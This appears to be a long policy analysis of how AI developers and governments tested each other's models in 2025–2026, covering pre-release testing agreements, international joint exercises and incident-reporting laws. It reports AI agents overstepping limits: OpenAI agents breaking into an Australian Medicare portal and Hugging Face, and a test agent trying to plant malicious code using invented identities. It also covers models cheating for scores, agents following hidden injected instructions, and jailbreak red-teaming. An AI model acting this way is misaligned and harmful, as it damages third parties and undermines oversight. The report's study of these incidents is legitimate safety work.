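By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI could answer the criticism of GPT-4o by pointing to GPT-5's improvements in resisting misuse and avoiding flattery, and Anthropic could point to significant progress against misuse in Opus 4.1. A company would have found it much harder to accept a bad result on a model it was about to sell.

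Neither company had agreed to fix anything. Both said they had learned from the results, but OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and neither report identifies a specific change made in response to the other company's findings. The exercise may have influenced later models in ways nobody described. The published evidence suggests that it had depth in what the companies disclosed, but gives little sign that it changed how either company built or released a model.

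The companies drew different lessons about repeating the exercise. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought common tools and standards would make them easier still. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and requires expertise in another company's models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach further.

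### The dispute over access to Claude

At the end of July 2025, after the testing period and about a month before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Wired reported on 1 August that Anthropic had accused OpenAI's technical staff of using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5's release, in violation of terms of service that bar customers from building competing products with Claude. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice, and that it was disappointed because its own API remained open to Anthropic.

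Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had helped set up the joint testing, told TechCrunch in August that the dispute was unrelated to it. The companies then published their reports on the same day, as planned, and thanked each other.

That is decent evidence that a narrow agreement can survive a commercial quarrel, although by then the tests were finished and only publication remained. A quarrel in mid-June would have been a harder test. Limits on purpose are also hard to enforce, as they are for the safety notices that Forum members exchange. According to Wired, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding and writing as well as on safety prompts, and all three use the same API.

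### Whether rivals can judge each other

A company has a reason to make a competitor's model look dangerous. It also has a reason to test leniently, because the competitor is testing its models at the same time and customers who lose confidence in one chatbot may lose it in the other.

The reports show little sign that either company exaggerated the other's faults. Anthropic praised o3 and admitted that its own Opus 4 was among the models most prone to indulging delusions. OpenAI checked Claude's lower jailbreak score and found reasons to discount most of the gap. Each company also acknowledged weaknesses in its methods. Anthropic had built its main testing software for Claude, and it blamed this almost entirely for the clear errors that GPT-4o and o3 made with software tools in about 6 percent of conversations.

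Some of the tests favoured the other company's models because they were built around weaknesses in the tester's own. OpenAI's staff had collected many of their trick prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around faults it knew Claude had. Because the biases ran in both directions, nobody could sensibly rank the companies from these reports, and both companies warned against trying.

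An independent tester can give every model the same test. UA.News reports that in 2026 the start-up Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios on models from several developers to measure how often they cheated to get a high score. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results can be compared across models, unlike those from the 2025 exercise, but one test of one behaviour is little evidence about safety in general.

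Defenders of mutual testing can reply that publication encourages both companies to report honestly, because each can respond to what the other publishes. This is a good check on exaggeration. If Anthropic had misrepresented GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had the expertise and motive to show it, and outsiders could have tested the public model themselves. Publication is a much weaker check on leniency, because a company has no reason to complain that its rival was too kind, and outsiders cannot tell whether either company softened its findings after the private exchange of results. Anthropic's release of several of its test tools is a better safeguard against leniency, because sceptics can use them to look for what Anthropic left out.

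### The agreement planned in 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had been working on a successor. They and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report. Each company would have used the other's API to look for vulnerabilities and dangers only in models already on sale. Each would also have promised not to keep the other's data.

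A contract could have made it harder for either side to withdraw access during a dispute, which was a weakness of the 2025 arrangement. The effect of the promise about data is less clear. It might stop a developer from keeping a rival's secret test questions and training its next model to pass them. But if it also required testers to delete the answers they collected, the testers would struggle to defend a criticism that the other company denied. Publishing the results was the main check on both companies in 2025, but none of the accounts of the plan mentions it.

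Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement by late November 2026, and accounts of what happened to the proposed deal conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described the talks as continuing, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, said details might still change. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reported that it was unclear whether the companies had completed the deal before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but his source was a podcast's summary of the coverage. The Information's own headline uses the word "neared", and its opening places the idea in the recent past, which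 fits a stalled plan better than an ongoing negotiation.

Ehsan suggests why lawyers might have balked. A rival that probes a model learns where its safeguards fail and could use the model's answers for distillation. If the rival warns of a danger and the developer carries on, the warning becomes evidence in a later lawsuit. The first developer to agree to testing takes on that risk while its competitors avoid it, so Ehsan doubts that mutual testing can stay voluntary.

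The concern about distillation seems overstated for models already on the market, since any paying customer can collect their answers. A tester given relaxed filters would get somewhat more. The concern about lawsuits is more serious. A developer's own tests already create a record of known faults, but a written warning from a competitor would be harder to play down in court. That risk could also make the testing useful, because a company that fears such a warning has a reason to fix the fault.

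Testing a rival's model would have the most effect before release, when its developer can still hold it back. In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, three or four Chinese developers and his own company, xAI, test each other's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He argued that companies now test their own models and that competitors would be much more likely to spot problems. He said the other developers had not accepted.

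Pre-release access would also give competitors an early look at each other's products. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI feared even independent evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, in a story The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four outside organisations, none of them a competing developer, as the first evaluators with access inside the company.

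## Governments testing models before release

Developers have been more willing to show an unreleased model to a government than to each other, since a government doesn't sell a competing product. By May 2026, five American developers had agreed to give a small testing office in the US Commerce Department access to their models before release. The agreements are voluntary, and the office has not announced any power to block the release of a model that does badly in testing.

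### The American agreements

The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 it signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

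The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the centre's work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre mainly tests how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Both administrations wanted this information, even though they disagreed about AI regulation.

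On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to match the new administration's priorities. The five agreements cover xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but not Meta and Amazon, which are.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total seems to include tests done after release, and NIST didn't say how many came early enough to affect a launch.

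Developers often supply the centre with models that have reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use secret knowledge of weapons or military networks that a developer's staff would lack.

Officials from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through a task force on AI and national security. The results therefore reach parts of the government as well as the developer. NIST said the agreements supported voluntary product improvements and a better understanding of AI within government. It did not announce any requirement to publish results or to delay a release because of them.

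### What the tests changed

On 12 September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of tests by the American centre and the UK AI Security Institute. Both institutes had tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models' release.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers a range of model versions, from one with no protection to one with every safeguard switched on. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also gave them descriptions of how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on forbidden content, and the classifiers' scores during tests. At critical stages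 the teams were in contact every day.

The testers found several weaknesses. Anthropic fixed some individually, but one jailbreak worked on many kinds of forbidden request, so the company restructured its safeguards to remove that whole class of weakness. Anthropic did not say how long these changes took.

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

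The centre's team at first thought nobody could exploit the two flaws, and learned otherwise only after further analysis. A short test might well have ended with that mistaken conclusion. The centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it attacked the version already on sale, so the pre-release period alone would not have been enough.

The British institute worked on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the launch of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. By OpenAI's account, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. During the tests, OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts, so an outsider trying the same attacks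 would probably have lost access partway through.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the two institutes worked together and that the companies made concrete security improvements as a result. These agreements seem deeper than the two companies' tests of each other's models, because the reports on those tests identified no such changes.

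But the developers wrote the detailed accounts themselves, and a company has little reason to publicize a flaw it decided not to fix. Neither company reported delaying a release because of what the testers found. The AI Security Institute said its work with developers was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help companies strengthen their systems. A one-day repair serves both aims and takes the developer little effort, but nobody has yet shown that a developer would accept a two-month delay on the same terms.

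### The June order

Just before the centre announced the May 2026 agreements, news reports suggested that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the Trump administration to consider compulsory review of new models. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June kept review voluntary.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design the new arrangement, including a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask the government whether its model qualified. If it did, the developer could offer the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early to strengthen their defences.

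The period ends when the developer plans to release the model to those other partners, which may be well before the public can use it. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers two days still meets the terms.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires only that the agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, and doesn't mention the Commerce Department's testing centre.

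| | Testing agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The centre in the Commerce Department | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director deciding which models qualify |
| Risks | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber capabilities decide which models qualify |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Power to block a release | None announced | None, since the order authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance |

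The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new arrangement might build on the centre's existing evaluations, because much of the government's technical expertise is there. That would be sensible, since the centre already has agreements with five developers and its usual work covers models that the order would not, such as one that is mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology. But if the NSA runs its own tests, two sets of government testers could ask a developer for the same unreleased model.

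Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed it could stop a model by other means. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

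Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way round Fable 5's safeguards on some cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said officials had given it no detailed written support for their position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

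The government can therefore use export law to take a model off the market after a bad finding, although in this case it did so after release. This could make companies either less or more willing to cooperate with voluntary testing. The Commerce Department houses the testing centre and also issued the directive, so a company that expects a test result to lead to a shutdown has a reason to show the testers less. It also has a reason to let them find a flaw before launch, when a repair costs less than three weeks without customers. Companies probably have more reason to cooperate on flaws that outsiders would soon discover anyway, and more reason to hold back on those that only a tester with privileged access would find.

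### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's agreement with the centre continued despite a serious dispute between the company and another part of the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month period for removing Anthropic's tools from government use. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian". Two lawsuits were still unresolved on 5 May, when the centre announced that Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement.

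Anthropic and the administration could agree about testing while disagreeing about weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude in ways that Anthropic would not permit. The centre's tests were meant to find out what malicious users could do with Claude, and Anthropic could allow them without giving up any of its restrictions.

The developer of Mythos also had good reasons to stay in the agreement that were unrelated to shared aims. It was fighting the label of a security risk, and shutting out the government's security testers would hardly have helped its case. Officials also had good reason to want a close look at the company. The case therefore shows that a narrow agreement can last through open hostility when both sides would lose by ending it, but it offers less evidence about what would happen if one of them stood to gain.

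Anthropic kept its agreement, but the dispute still affected the centre. In April the administration removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the centre lost a director with inside knowledge of two developers. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

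Anthropic's cooperation with Britain had a setback in 2026, though the two had no comparable public quarrel. In September, the Financial Times reported that the company had not let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision worried British officials, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other developers.

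Neither side gave a reason. American restrictions allowed only selected US organisations to use Mythos 5.1, but that may not be the reason, since the British institute tested Mythos 5 despite similar limits.

The results of those tests may have mattered more. Weeks earlier, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed failures in security controls as well as the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment.

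Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 from testing because it thought another test was unsafe, because the last test had embarrassed it, or for some reason nobody has mentioned. A voluntary arrangement would allow any of these, so a developer can remain a partner for years and still withhold the model that the testers most want to see.

### An office with $10 million and no permanent head

The American centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* said on 8 November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Even if it spent all of this on the five developers with testing agreements, it would have only $2 million a year for each.

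Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has no permanent legal basis either. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed when Tom's Hardware reported on the centre in May.

According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about the reports that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research.

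One partial exception is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the centre and published in October. The questions have both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale tried them on roughly 30 advanced models, which generally answered about half correctly, while the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This is useful research, but Scale published it, and a new test is not an official finding about whether a particular model is safe to release.

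Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a weapon could guide someone who wants to build one. The June order also classified the government's cyber testing. But the centre could say that it had tested a model, found a serious weakness and confirmed the repair, without describing the weakness. As long as it publishes nothing, the public has to rely on developers to disclose what government testers found.

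Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not respond to specific questions. Critics worry that political staff might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

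Political influence could make the tests too harsh as well as too lenient. The centre tests models from a company that the administration has fought in court, alongside models from that company's competitors. If political staff can influence the results, developers may fear that a hostile White House will exaggerate a flaw. That fear would weaken a government tester's main advantage over a rival developer, which is having no stake in which company wins.

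OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promoted independent evaluation firms, some of which now work inside the companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. Government testers have access to classified knowledge that a private firm would usually lack. This advantage is more durable than their independence from the developer. A developer can drop a private evaluator whose findings it dislikes, but under a voluntary agreement it can also refuse a government tester.

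In September the White House relied more on companies to check themselves, when Trump signed a voluntary accord with six of them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. The accord does not replace the testing agreements, but it makes the future of the centre's small budget less certain.

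### Joint tests by the international network

Governments have also tested models together through a network of AI safety institutes and similar public bodies, which has run joint exercises to develop common methods. One exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

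The same governments took part in the next exercise, on AI agents. The network published the results on 17 July 2025 alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The British institute led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore's led that on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

For the work on fraud and leaks, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in English and in each of eight other languages, from French and Japanese to Kiswahili and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, so that a mistake could not send anyone's money or passwords anywhere. The tasks were of three kinds:

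- The user asks for something harmful, such as a forged passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent passes if it does not carry out the hidden instruction.
- The user asks for something harmless but vague or unexpectedly risky, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it finishes the task safely or asks for clarification.

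The larger model passed about 46 percent of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23 percent. The best result for any language was about 57 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations. English did slightly better than the other languages overall, but not with both models or on every kind of task.

On the vague tasks, an agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work the tools, as well as by behaving dangerously, so these figures don't mean that the agents behaved dangerously more than half the time. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks, sometimes because of faults in the simulated tools. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Some agents also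 noticed that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more willing to do something harmful.

The institutes had two other models grade the agents' behaviour and compared their grades with human reviewers'. One model disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually more lenient. In one case, both treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A government that relied on a model to grade its tests could therefore pass agents that a person would have failed, and the error would be larger in some languages than others.

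Seah and colleagues also concluded that testers should examine every step an agent takes as well as the outcome. If an agent booked the right flight but first sent the customer's passport number to the wrong company, a tester who looked only at the booking would record a success.

An exercise like this requires little of governments. The report doesn't name the models, so no country had to see its own company do badly, and the purpose was to improve the tests rather than to judge the models. No government gains by secretly using a worse method, which makes this a coordination problem and helps explain why the work has continued despite disagreements over wider AI policy.

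In February 2025 France hosted an AI summit in Paris and signed its declaration, but the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign. The British government still helped write test questions, and five months after the summit France and the United Kingdom jointly published the test results on AI agents.

The American case is harder to interpret. The United States was not listed as a participant in either exercise. The quarrel over the Paris summit declaration can't explain its absence from the language exercise, because the network published those results just as the summit opened. The United States continued to work with the British institute on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the summer of 2025.

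The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in early December 2025, where the participating governments agreed to strengthen their joint work on measurement and evaluation. They also confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Dropping it from the network's name too may have made it easier for governments that disagree about AI safety to keep testing models together.

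## Reporting serious incidents to governments

A government that tests a model before release still has to rely on others to learn what the model does afterwards and what unreleased models do inside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and into the systems of Hugging Face. The Australian government found out almost three months later, from an email to a public mailbox. Several governments now have laws that set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but most of these laws would probably not have required a report of the Australian break-in.

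### How Australia found out

An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service at about four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States, the date most accounts use). Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent accessed unpublished statistics and internal file names but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

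Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the break-in at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

OpenAI then said nothing to Australia about the break-in for four weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but they didn't discuss it, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI later attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

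OpenAI emailed the notice at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an address where members of the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked that mailbox once a day and first saw the message on the afternoon of 11 September. After the weekend, they began checking whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute first heard about it nine days after the email.

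Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 23 September, from New York. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce it before they were ready to. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

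At least 38 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of them and the Australian government for nine. A legal deadline for companies would not have shortened the government's nine days, which were lost to an unmonitored mailbox, a weekend and slow escalation within the bureaucracy. The email's subject, a security vulnerability, probably added to the delay. Hobbyists send similar messages to such mailboxes, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the email for one of those.

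### Hugging Face and the search it prompted

The attack on Hugging Face became public much faster than the Australian incident because the victim knew about it first. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source. That was nine days after the attack began, whereas in Australia eight weeks passed before even the developer knew that anything had happened.

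Hugging Face's disclosure also led OpenAI to discover the Australian break-in. OpenAI told the Sydney hearing that it had found the breaches in Australia while reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face became public. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack, OpenAI might never have reviewed its old records, and Services Australia might still have the flaw. Kwon said the company was extending its review back to November 2025.

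A victim that monitors its own systems well can detect and report a breach without the developer's help. Many will not be monitoring that well, and Albanese said the Australian investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. When the victim misses a breach, reporting depends on the developer looking for signs of one, recognising them and telling someone.

### What four sets of rules require

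California was ahead of most governments in making developers report serious incidents. Its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

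The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the deadlines. China's Cyberspace Administration issued measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents in September 2025. These aren't specifically about AI, and they require whoever runs the affected network to report.

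| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | 1 November 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Operators of networks in China |
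| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Incidents in the top three of four grades of severity |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others |
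| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, as in California | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets | Officials must protect business secrets |
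| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by other laws; heavier if concealment leads to serious harm |

The two American laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
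- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm. The law reserves that term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count.

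When nobody has been hurt, an incident is reportable only if the AI deceived its developer. For example, if an agent breaks into a bank and reads the bank's files without deceiving its developer, the incident is not reportable unless it causes catastrophic harm.

The report is short in both states. It includes the date, a plain statement of what happened, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can amend the report if it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028.

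The fines under both laws are small. They apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine cannot exceed 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither law fines them for failing to do so. The maximum European fine is at least 3 percent of annual revenue, although the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

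SB 53 also lets California's attorney general fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that promises more than the law requires, such as a call to the victim within a day, can therefore be fined for breaking that promise. This makes voluntary pledges somewhat enforceable, but it also gives companies a good reason to make their next frameworks vague.

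### The Medicare break-in under each law

California's SB 53 was the only law both in force and plausibly applicable to OpenAI's internal test. It covers developers' internal use of their models, so it could apply to this unreleased model if the model was above the computing threshold. But it probably did not require a report, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published accounts describe an agent breaking into someone else's website, not deceiving OpenAI. If the event had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia.

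New York's law was not yet in force, but the incident probably wouldn't have qualified under it either, because its definition is the same as California's. If the incident had qualified and the model had operated at least partly in New York, the report would have been due by 15 August. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the reporting period once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. This wording directly addresses OpenAI's excuse, since a company can keep validating the facts after it files. California's reporting period starts at "discovering" the incident, so a company could argue that it hadn't discovered one until it finished checking.

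The European case is hypothetical too, because the victim was in Australia and the AI Act generally doesn't cover testing before a model goes on the market. Suppose OpenAI had already been selling the model in Europe and the portal had belonged to the French health service. The incident would hardly have met the Act's own definition of a serious incident, because it caused no serious harm to anyone's health or property and no lasting disruption. But the code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and it requires a first report within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved, so OpenAI would have had to tell the AI Office by 17 August. OpenAI could have argued that reading some statistics and file names was not serious, but making a government server carry out a model's instructions seems serious in the ordinary sense of the word.

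If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, China's rules would have given the ministry two hours to report the break-in after learning of it, but only if the incident was serious enough. The thresholds include a leak of personal data on more than a million people and direct losses above 5 million yuan, and the Medicare breach fell far below both. Even if the breach had qualified, the two hours would have begun between 11 and 15 September, when Services Australia read OpenAI's email and confirmed the flaw. The report would therefore have come later than under any other rule in the table, even though the two-hour deadline is the shortest.

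The two American laws also don't require a developer to notify the owner of a system its agent entered. OpenAI could have filed its report on time in California or New York while Services Australia went on running a website with an open flaw.

Australian law imposed no such duty either. Its 2024 cybersecurity legislation requires businesses above a certain turnover to report ransom payments within 72 hours, as Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill* explains, but OpenAI's agent had not asked for money. In November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider making AI companies report incidents by set deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator, and Information Age expects dedicated legislation in 2027.

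### What a government can pass on

The channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up can carry only what companies have already told their own governments. Even if the two governments promised to warn each other within an hour of learning of an incident, a Californian developer could still lawfully take 15 days to tell anyone in government about it.

Domestic law also has to make developers report any incident that would trigger an international report. Paul Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access should be such a trigger, but the federal government would not reliably learn of that event under either American law. If an agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, the government would find out only if someone had been hurt, the model had deceived its developer, or the developer chose to disclose it.

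Even a report filed on time goes first to a state office in California or New York, which may pass it to the federal government but doesn't have to. California's officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on. These concerns are reasonable, but each gives an official a reason to hold back a report that another country urgently needs.

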